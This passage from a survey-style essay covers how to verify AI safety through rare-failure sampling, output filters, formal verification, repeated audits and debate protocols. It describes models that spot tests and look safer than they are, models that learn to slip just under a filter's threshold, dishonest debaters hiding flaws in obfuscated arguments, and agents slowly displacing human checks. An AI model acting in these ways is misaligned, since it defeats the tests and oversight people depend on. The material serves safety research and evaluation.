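Choosing the method is also a hard problem. To know exactly how much a simulation would improve on a rule, the assistant would have to run the simulation, which defeats the purpose. Levine and colleagues suggest training models to choose, with a reward for accuracy and a penalty for effort. This avoids the problem because a trained model can guess quickly from signs such as unfamiliar details or large sums of money. But it will have seen few examples of rare, high-stakes cases, where a wrong guess does the most harm.

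More effort doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Suppose the simulation wrongly concludes in 5% of unusual cases that Bob would agree, and each mistake causes a loss of 3. The expected loss is 0.15, which is more than the 0.12 the simulation could gain, so the assistant would do better to follow the rule.

### When a shortcut stays close to the ideal

A shortcut's expected loss is the chance that it leads to a worse action than the ideal method would, multiplied by how much worse that action is. If a rule is wrong for one command in 1,000, an assistant that runs 2,000 commands a day will make about two mistakes daily. That may be acceptable if each mistake wastes five minutes of Alice's time, but not if one of them could delete the only copy of a database.

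Mistakes should be rare if the assistant can reliably observe whatever the rule depends on and new cases resemble the ones the rule was written for. Alice's company can estimate the error rate by having people review a random sample of routine decisions, which would also show whether an old rule has stopped working. A random sample will probably miss very rare disasters, so the company also needs to limit the damage from any single mistake, for example by keeping backups.

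When an action is irreversible and the situation is unfamiliar, neither protection applies. A simulated agreement is then a poor substitute for a real one, so the assistant should ask Alice or wait for Bob to land.

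## Testing the situations where failure matters most

A random sample of the assistant's decisions will probably miss the rare disasters, so Alice's company also needs to test the dangerous situations directly. Nayebi recommends this too, and calls the groups of situations where failure would do the most harm "safety-critical slices". Concentrating on them reduces D but weakens the guarantees elsewhere.

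### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of situations. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which is about 5% when pn = 3. So if the model passes all n tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at that confidence takes about three million tests if the model passes them all, and about 4.7 million if it fails one.

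A failure rate of one in a million can still be too high. At that rate, a system that handles a million requests a day would fail about once a day, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that the most widely used models could fail thousands of times a day.

Most of the three million tests would be wasted on harmless commands. Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's commands is irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money. The company could test only those, a method statisticians call stratified sampling. It would then need 3,000 tests without a failure to show that fewer than one in 1,000 irreversible commands go wrong. Irreversible failures would therefore make up less than 0.001 × 0.001 of all commands, or one in a million.

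The saving depends on the list being complete. Suppose the company overlooks scripts that delete files as a side effect. If these make up one in 10,000 commands and half of them go wrong, the true failure rate is more than 50 in a million, and the 3,000 tests would not reveal the problem.

### Separate budgets for each group

Nayebi suggests giving each slice its own ε and δ. For the assistant, ε could be how far its safety estimate may lie from Alice's, and δ how often it may lie further away than that. Here is one way to set the budgets:

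| Commands | Share of all commands | ε | δ | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 4,100 |
| Changes to live code | 4.9% | 0.05 | 1% | 410 |
| Everything else | 95% | 0.2 | 5% | 82 |

The company wants 95% confidence in all three results together, so it splits the 5% chance of being misled equally among the three groups. This raises the numerator in 3/n from 3 to ln(3/0.05), or about 4.1. At ten seconds per judgment, Alice could finish all 4,600 tests in 13 hours, whereas three million would take her nearly a year without a break.

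To combine the budgets, we weight each one by its group's share of commands. Overall, up to 4.8% of estimates may miss their tolerance, and the average gap among the rest is at most 0.19. These totals are high almost entirely because of commands that can do little harm.

Nayebi's Theorem 1 is stricter because it applies the smallest ε to every objective and gives each an equal share of δ. If ordinary commands had to meet the budget for irreversible ones, the second term of his bound would be a million times larger for the ordinary commands. But each group with its own budget counts as a separate objective, so with a very long list of groups, the number of objectives, M, would become the problem instead of D.

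### Making rare failures common

Sorting commands doesn't help if failures are very rare even within the dangerous group. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse the same request 9,999 times and then comply. Importance sampling estimates such rates with the help of a second model that fails much more often. The formula is

Pr(harmful answer) = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) × h(x) ],

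where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the second model give answer x, h(x) is 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over the second model's answers.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the second model makes every harmful answer 100,000 times more likely. Out of 1,000 samples from the second model, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.00001 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 0.001 / 1,000, or one in a million, with a typical error of about 10%. Testers would need about 100 million samples from the original model to see 100 failures.

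The method underestimates the failure rate if the second model misses some of the ways the original model fails. If it never produces a kind of answer that accounts for half of the original model's failures, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the samples will still look normal.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the second model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations to steer it away from refusing. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random attempts. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force to give similar estimates. For example, 500 samples were enough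 to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can change the estimate enormously. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised their estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%, though their brute-force checks used only 10,000 samples each, too few to confirm a figure as low as the first. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another, so a test of a dangerous request needs many versions of it.

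Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the second model by adjusting the original's weights until the rare event becomes common. They checked the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples from the smaller of the two models tested, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. But the models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and rare-event analysis of language models is "still in its infancy", according to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*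 (2026).

### When the trigger is rare

A model can also fail every time on an input that it receives very rarely. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem with tiny language models of one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 inputs.

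The best methods searched for inputs that triggered the token, then used importance sampling to correct for the search. Another method took the model's internal state just before the output, split it into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

Searching for triggers can fail even when they exist. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers. If a model misbehaved only after a secret password, a search would also fail to find the password.

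In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), the search methods look less reliable on the same benchmark. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true answers, which real testers wouldn't have. Without that adjustment, the search methods often found no trigger for the rarest events and estimated their probability as zero, the worst possible error for a safety test. The recombination method tended to overestimate instead, so a company that fears a missed danger more than a false alarm might reasonably prefer it.

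Testers can also approach a rare event in stages. They keep the worst tenth of their test inputs, create variations that are at least as bad, keep the worst tenth of those, and so on. Six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. It took as few as 200 queries and didn't require access to the models' internals. The prompts were artificial, so the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

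Working in stages requires a way to tell which harmless results came closest to failure. Length is easy to rank, but a database is either deleted or not, so testers would need some measure of partial progress towards deletion, such as whether the assistant looked up the database password.

### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from queries that haven't yet caused a failure. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A larger set of queries usually contains one with a higher elicitation probability. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

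Suppose Q(100) is 0.01% and Q(1,000) is 0.1%. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold increase gives a Q of 0.56% for 10,000 queries and 2.1% for 100,000. The actual method fits the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about making dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was 0.17 orders of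 magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

These forecasts are useful for deciding where to test more, but they're a weak basis for declaring a system safe. The researchers never forecast more than 1,000 times beyond their test size, and they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

### Filtering the outputs

Developers can also use a second model as a filter that scores each answer and blocks the ones that look harmful. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer less than once in 10,000 times, and the filter misses fewer than one in 100 of those. Fewer than one answer in a million is then both harmful and unblocked. Confirming the two rates takes about 37,000 tests of the model and 370 of the filter, all without a failure. The filter must be tested on harmful answers like the ones this model would really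 give, which are hard to collect because the model rarely gives them. Importance sampling can help to supply them.

Training can undermine this arithmetic. Developers often train a model to avoid being blocked, and as Ball and Haupt (2025) explain in *Don't Walk the Line*, this tends to produce answers just on the safe side of the filter's threshold, where the filter is least reliable. They instead reward answers for being far from the threshold on either side:

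reward = helpfulness + |t − 0.5|,

where t is the filter's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe. They then had GPT-4.1 judge the answers, with the filter in place both before and after training.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
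| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The improvement depends on a good filter. When Ball and Haupt dropped the helpfulness term and used a smaller filter, the 7B model's helpfulness score fell from 2.99 to 2.10. The reward also favours obviously harmful answers, because the filter can easily block them. That could make the model more dangerous if run without the filter. And if the filter rates some kind of harmful answer as very likely safe, training may make the model produce more of it. Großmann cites proofs that filtering inputs or outputs has computational limits in general.

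### Finding the few variables that matter

When a critic in the online discussion of his bounds suggested natural latents as a way to make D small, Nayebi agreed that the idea fits. The concept comes from John Wentworth and David Lorell. A natural latent Λ is a summary of many features X₁, …, X_n that meets two conditions, at least approximately. Given Λ, the features are independent of each other:

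P(X₁, …, X_n | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(X_n | Λ).

It must also be possible to work out Λ when any one of the features is missing.

For example, a command's 50 features might include the server's name, the login and the size of the database. These features might be related only because some commands run on the live system and others on a test copy. "Live or test" is then a natural latent, because the other 49 features would reveal it even if one were hidden. If safety depended only on this variable, the company would have two situations to test instead of 2^50. Alice and the assistant would probably recognise the same variable, even if they looked at different features.

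But the second condition excludes anything that only one feature reveals. If a missing backup is the only sign of danger, the natural latent leaves out that danger. Natural latents therefore seem better for dividing commands into broad groups than for finding unusual hazards within those groups.

### Models that suspect a test

Testers must be able to list the dangerous situations, sample from them and recognise a failure. They can tolerate missing some failures if the misses are random. If a judge catches 90% of failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no detected failures rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n. But no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the judge never catches.

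The model must also behave the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful if it can detect tests. Suppose a model classified 96% of test cases as likely tests, and its good behaviour in those cases were no evidence about real use. Three million clean tests would then provide only as much evidence as 120,000, and the lowest failure rate we could rule out would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000. Even this assumes that the other 4% of cases are typical of real use.

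Großmann describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on texts about evaluation procedures. The models then refused more of the harmful prompts in safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is.

More realistic tests would help. OpenAI estimates how often models misbehave by simulating real deployments, but Eshra and colleagues note that this becomes less precise when the behaviour is rare. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a range of inputs broad enough to include everything the model might encounter in real use. The estimate would then cover failures that occur only in real use, but so far the methods have worked only on much simpler problems.

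Jones and colleagues propose measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment as well, on real queries. For irreversible actions, Alice's company can't wait for failures to happen, but it can count near misses. If the assistant tries to delete live data and a permission check stops it, the company learns about the failure and still has the data.

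## Verifying behaviour in restricted cases

Tests can miss failures on inputs that nobody tried. Formal verification aims to prove that a system will never do a certain thing, whatever input it receives. No method can provide such proofs for every system, but some methods work for particular kinds of system or for a limited period.

### Why there is no general method

The argument about programs that delete a file also applies to AI agents. In Nayebi's version, an agent runs an arbitrary program and disables its off switch if the program ever finishes. A verifier that could always tell whether an agent might do something catastrophic would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi proves that no such verifier can exist even if it can consult an oracle of any fixed strength, as long as the agents can consult it too.

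The impossibility is one-sided, because a search through all of an agent's possible runs, shortest first, will eventually find misbehaviour if any is possible. If none is possible, the search never ends, and no one can be sure at any point that the next run won't contain misbehaviour.

The proof rules out a single method that works for all agents, but it doesn't stop us from proving that a particular agent is safe. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) also points out that today's language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so they can't run arbitrary programs. Whether such a model is safe is therefore decidable in principle, and the obstacle is computing time.

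### Hardness for restricted models

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers. If every layer is linear, linear programming finds the worst possible output in polynomial time. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), even a tiny uncertainty in the weights makes verifying these linear networks at least as hard as any problem in NP.

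Most networks also contain ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If we fix which units pass their numbers on, the network is linear again, but 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations of settings. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete.

Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and tractable at once. For feed-forward networks, this follows from Katz's result if P ≠ NP. Agarwal also argues that a finite number of tests can't settle how a system behaves on infinitely many inputs. Her example is a classifier that outputs 1 for every input above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers unless someone tests an input between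 those values.

But a single test at 0.05 tells them apart, and a verifier that can look inside the classifier only has to read θ. The second argument therefore applies only to verifiers who can't see a model's weights and don't know where to test. A company that rents its assistant from someone else could realistically be in that position.

Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula over, say, 50 yes-or-no features and builds a policy that behaves safely exactly when the formula is true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^50 combinations of features. One combination that makes the formula false would prove the policy unsafe, but nobody knows a short way to prove in general that no such combination exists.

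Yao says this hardness extends to practical requirements, such as at most one failure in a billion, but the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest possible nonzero failure rate, about 10^(−15) for 50 features. About three billion random tests without a failure would be good evidence that the rate is below one in a billion, regardless of the number of features, so very high reliability is much easier to verify than perfection.

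### A limited period

If Alice's company asks only whether the assistant will misbehave within its next H steps, the halting problem no longer matters, because the company can simulate H steps and check. Nayebi states in Proposition 5 that, when H is reasonably small, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the chance of misbehaviour is exactly zero.

The proof establishes a weaker claim. Its algorithm runs the agent many times and outputs "safe" if the agent misbehaves in fewer than a quarter of the runs, so an agent that deletes the database in one run out of ten would pass. A better algorithm is unlikely to establish the exact claim. An agent could choose random values for the variables in a 3-SAT formula and misbehave if they satisfy it. This takes only a few steps, and the chance of misbehaviour is zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast exact test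 would solve an NP-hard problem.

The company can quickly show by ordinary random testing that misbehaviour within H steps is rare. Nayebi also wants to keep the agent's details private, so he adds random noise to each result. Even with the least noise he allows, the company would need about five million runs instead of 3,000 to support the claim that the agent misbehaves in at most one run in 1,000.

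### Systems that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding the halting problem by building only systems that are certain to halt. If such a system takes inputs of L bits, someone could in principle check all 2^L of them. For a prompt of 100 characters at eight bits each, that is 2^800 checks. The paper gives 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but 2^80 checks would take about 38 million years at a billion a second.

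Melo and colleagues' better idea is to build the guarantee into the system. A judge function checks each output, and the system replaces any output it rejects with a harmless standard answer, whatever happens inside the network. Writing the judge is easy for a rule like "no payment above $100" but hard for one like "no misleading explanation". Melo and colleagues assume that the judge is always right, whereas the learned filters that developers use miss some harmful answers.

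Agents run a model in a loop, which may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps, or a reward that shrinks over time:

U = R − αe^(βt),

where R is the reward for the result and t is the running time. If R is at most 10, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per minute, no result is worth having after 23 minutes. The counter seems safer, because the penalty works only if the agent really does maximise this reward. And as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned. The assistant could delete a database in its first second and then stop.

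### Neural-network verifiers

Complete verifiers, such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou, always reach the right answer on the networks they cover, but they can take exponential time. Katz and colleagues first used Reluplex on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each.

Incomplete verifiers are faster because they don't have to reach a verdict on every network. They calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output. If the whole range is safe, so is the network, but if part of it is unsafe, the network may still be safe. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference, which is always zero. A crude verifier that tracks only each unit's range, 0 to 1, puts the output between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range into four equal pieces and checking each one narrows this to between −0.25 and 0.25. But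 with 50 inputs, splitting each range into four gives 4^50 pieces, about 10^30, which is too many to check.

Tools such as α-β-CROWN also track how the units depend on each other, which solves this example without splitting. They can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters. A typical guarantee is that slightly changing the pixels of one particular image won't change its label. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to write "doesn't mislead Alice" as a condition on a network's output numbers.

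### Verifying what surrounds the model

The software that controls what a model can do is often easier to verify than the model itself. Suppose 20 yes-or-no variables describe a company's permission system, such as whether a backup exists and whether Alice has approved a command. That makes about a million states, and a computer can quickly search all the ones an assistant could reach through any sequence of actions. If none of them involves deleting data without a backup, the system is guaranteed to prevent such deletions by any assistant, including a hostile one. The guarantee covers only what the 20 variables describe, and it holds only if the real software matches that description. With 50 variables, there would be too many states to search one by one.

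*CAGE* (2026) proves that, for agents that rely on information from software tools, two guarantees that are each correct can fail in combination. Suppose an assistant may pay a regular supplier up to $100 and a new supplier up to $90, and it is about to pay $88 to a supplier listed as regular. If only the amount is wrong, by up to $5, the payment is at most $93, which is allowed. If only the listing is wrong and the supplier is new, $88 is also allowed. But if both are wrong, a new supplier could get $93, which is over the $90 limit.

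A guarantee also applies only when its premises hold. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) combines several machine-checked guarantees into a single limit for a whole system. One of these guarantees concerns how much small edits to a text change its internal representation. The premise of that guarantee held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short adversarial queries.

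### Checking values with a few questions

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Daniel Brown and colleagues looked for a test that would show whether an agent shares a person's values. Under strong assumptions, a fixed number of questions is enough to test the agent's alignment across any number of environments. The main assumptions are that the agent is rational and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features.

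Suppose the only features are tasks finished and records lost, and Alice thinks one record is worth 50 tasks. She asks whether the assistant would give up a record to finish 49 more tasks, and then whether it would do so for 51. If it answers no and then yes, it values a record at between 49 and 51 tasks. It will make the same choice as Alice whenever the trade-off is outside that range, however many situations it meets.

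The test fails if the assistant cares about something that isn't on the list, such as staying switched on. Both questions leave that feature unchanged, so nothing can be learned about it from the answers. The test also requires the assistant to answer according to the values it will act on.

Later work on a related problem shows how much depends on the simple form of the reward. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, study how many labelled examples are needed to prove that a learned model is exactly right. For some circuits, allowing one extra gate makes the number exponential. Intuitively, the extra gate can reverse the answer on one particular input, so the examples have to include every input. Tolerating a fixed percentage of errors avoids this, but an error rate of 0.1% on 2^50 inputs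 still allows about a trillion mistakes.

### Does the obstacle survive the restrictions?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite systems doesn't solve the verification problem. He accepts that verifying one fixed finite system is decidable, though PSPACE-hard in the worst case. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement holds for all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita uses this result to argue, against Melo and colleagues, that certifying a self-improving AI's current version isn't enough because it could become a different finite system.

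That is a good reason not to rely on an old certificate, but the company only has to verify the next version before using it, not all finite systems.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This goes too far, because the assistant could learn something new every day and still be provably unable to delete data without a backup, as long as it can't change the permission system. The theorem rules out a single algorithm for all systems, but not a proof about this one. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply if the system can make only certain kinds of change, though that restriction would prevent some self-improvement.

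Another of his theorems states that for any audit of a finite set of inputs, there is a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. Building that system requires knowing the inputs in advance. If auditors choose enough inputs at random after the system is finished, only rare failures are likely to go undetected.

When Großmann claims that alignment is "not solvable", he is denying only that general guarantees are available in open-ended deployment, since he accepts narrow ones. He relies partly on further hardness results. For example, verifying even simple properties of one type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it can take exponential memory.

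He also considers Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Any guarantee would depend on the world model, and he doubts that anyone can make one accurate enough for an open environment. His doubt seems justified for a requirement like "cause no harm", which would need a model of nearly everything, but a model with 20 variables may be enough for the backup rule.

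### Repeated audits and slow harms

Neither argument rules out a series of short audits. The company could check the assistant for the coming month, then check it again before the month ends or whenever it changes. Each audit needs only a procedure that works for this system over this period. If each audit limits the chance of a serious failure to 0.01%, the total chance over ten years is at most 1.2%. Showing this by sampling would take about 30,000 simulated months without a serious failure per audit. The company would also have to keep each new version switched off until its audit was finished because, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, it would otherwise be acting without a certificate.

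Some harms take longer than a month to appear. Suppose the assistant schedules a script that will delete a database on day 40. The first audit ends too early to catch it. The second will catch it if the simulation starts from a copy of the real system, including its scheduled scripts, but not if it starts from a clean installation.

Gradual harms are harder to catch. Suppose the assistant takes over 4% of the team's remaining manual checks each month, and the audit allows a change of up to 5% from the previous month. Every audit passes, but people do only 61% of the original checks after one year and 23% after three. If the audit instead required people to do at least 80% of the original number, the assistant would fail in the sixth month.

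A chain of certificates can add up to a lasting one if each audit proves what the next one assumes, although Gumbau Mezquita says it never can. For example, if an audit shows that whenever people do at least 80% of the checks, they will still do at least 80% a month later, then that minimum holds for as long as the system stays the same. A new version has to pass the same audit before it replaces the old one. Nayebi's bound on the gradual loss of human control can't replace such a limit, because it was already weak after ten rounds and weakens with each further round.

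A fixed limit works only for harms that someone has thought to measure. Großmann cites research in which individually safe answers combine to reveal harmful information, so a judge that checks one answer at a time would approve them all. He also describes a study of predictive policing by Danielle Ensign and colleagues. Police record more crime where they patrol more, and a program that learns from those records sends still more patrols to the same area. The imbalance can keep growing even if the records are accurate wherever the police go. The program could pass every monthly audit that compared its predictions with recorded crime. Dividing the number of recorded crimes by the number of patrols would expose the problem, but an auditor would have to think of doing that.

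## Checking answers through debate and interactive proofs

In debate, one AI model defends an answer, a second model looks for flaws in it, and a person who couldn't have checked the answer alone decides which model is right. This relies on flaws being easier to recognise than to find. For example, an auditor who would never think of dividing recorded crimes by patrols might see the point at once if somebody else raised it. Debate can greatly reduce how much a person has to judge, but it doesn't reduce the number of values or situations on which people and AI systems must agree.

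### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by having two of them take turns making short statements about a question. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's lies.

Suppose Alice's assistant adds up eight invoices, for $12, $7, $30, $5, $18, $9, $4 and $15, and reports a total of $110. The true total is $100, and a second model, the critic, disputes the answer. Alice makes the assistant split each disputed total into two halves:

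| Assistant's claim | Its split | True values | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight: 110 | 54 + 56 | 54 and 46 | The last four |
| Last four: 56 | 27 + 29 | 27 and 19 | The last two |
| Last two: 29 | 4 + 25 | 4 and 15 | The last invoice |

Alice looks at the last invoice, sees $15 instead of $25, and rules against the assistant. She has checked three small additions and one invoice. The assistant can't hide a wrong total, because its halves have to add up to that total, so at least one of them must be wrong. If the total had been right, the assistant could have given correct halves every time, and the critic would have ended up at an invoice that matched.

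Doubling the list adds only one step. For 2^20 invoices, about a million, Alice would check 20 additions and one invoice. At ten seconds each, that takes three and a half minutes, whereas reading every invoice would take four months without a break.

### What the honest side has to compute

In theory, debate can settle much harder questions than sums. Irving and colleagues showed that if both models play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can answer any question in PSPACE. A judge who evaluates answers directly can handle only questions in NP. The reason is that a debate works like a board game: two perfect players settle who can force a win by playing just once, and the judge only has to look at the final position. (Every PSPACE question is decidable, so this doesn't get around the undecidability of verifying arbitrary programs.)

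This method is flawed because perfect play may need unlimited computation. Suppose the models disagree about a calculation with 2^100 steps. Repeatedly halving the disputed part would narrow it to a single step in 100 rounds, but in the first round the honest side has to know the state of the calculation after 2^99 steps. At a billion steps a second, computing that state would take 20 trillion years.

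*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the rules so that the honest side needs only polynomial computation and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper treats human judgment as an oracle, which the models can query but not inspect. For a calculation that takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest side needs on the order of T log T steps, and the judge needs S log T steps and a constant number of human judgments. During training, the debaters predict what a person would say, and only the judge's few questions go to human raters. A rater could therefore help train a model to write contracts by judging a fixed number of sentences per contract, however long the contract was.

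The drawback is that the models must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a careful person could check, given enough time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that, for a large code change, this means documenting how and why every piece works and answering every plausible objection in advance.

The judge needs to read very little of what the models write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide correctly. In the paper's basic method, called cross-examination, the assistant writes down every intermediate result and the critic gives the location of one wrong step. The judge reads that location, the result there and the two values used to compute it. If each of s steps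 produces one bit, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 for a million steps.

They prove that O(log n) bits are enough for every problem in PSPACE, where n is the length of the input, and that at least log₂(n) bits are needed if the answer depends on the whole input. Their conclusion mentions around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but that is the best case because O(log n) allows any fixed multiple of log n. For a calculation with n³ steps on an input of that length, their formula gives 63, which is still tiny. However, the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as the original proposal does. It also counts only bits, not the time a person needs to understand what a bit refers to.

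### Obfuscated arguments

The invoice debate was short because the assistant wrote out only the disputed parts, but the critic also had to know which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described how a dishonest debater can exploit this requirement with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw nobody can find.

Suppose the assistant claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both models that the number isn't prime, so it must have a factor. The assistant divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't there. Exactly one of those ten claims is false. To find the false one, the critic would have to start factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer. The critic can only guess, with one chance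 in ten of choosing the right range and one in 1,000 of choosing correctly three times in a row.

The critic then insists to Alice that there is a mistake but can't show her where. She can't accept this as proof, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Obfuscation arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation* solves the problem by asking the critic for probabilities instead of a flaw. The assistant becomes the prover and the critic becomes the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

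1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
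4. A random draw from these probabilities provides answers for the moment. Depending on its bet, the prover gains or loses the difference between what those answers imply for the main claim and the estimator's earlier probability.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses, and the possible rewards grow from round to round.

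In the prime-number example, the estimator gives the number a 0% chance of being prime. It places a factor in one of the ten ranges but can't identify which, so it gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. The prover can't identify the range either. If it picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it breaks even on average. The prover therefore can't gain on average from a flaw that neither model can find. The estimator only has to report its uncertainty accurately, much like the calibrated forecasters in Collina and colleagues' agreement protocols.

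The main theorem shows that an honest prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims, and whose argument isn't too fragile, gets an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds against any estimator, where ρ measures fragility. A prover that answers only a fraction c of questions correctly gets at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η against a good estimator, where η is an error that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. Training should therefore favour honest answers. If the prover's average payoff stays below 1/ρ^(d+1), the developers can tell that training has failed.

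The computation is heavier than it sounds. The estimator's cost contains the factor 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is already about a billion. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the honest payoff is only 1/256, so η has to be far smaller than that. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so in practice the developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. And the guarantee concerns the average over many questions, which leaves room for mistakes on a few important ones. (The July 2026 text corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint, so anyone citing the theorem should use the newer version.)

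### Arguments that survive a few errors

A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published studies support it, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. For that to happen every time, each study would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the claim, one error is enough. If there is always one error, equally likely to be in any of the 50, each study is wrong only 2% of the time but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 50.

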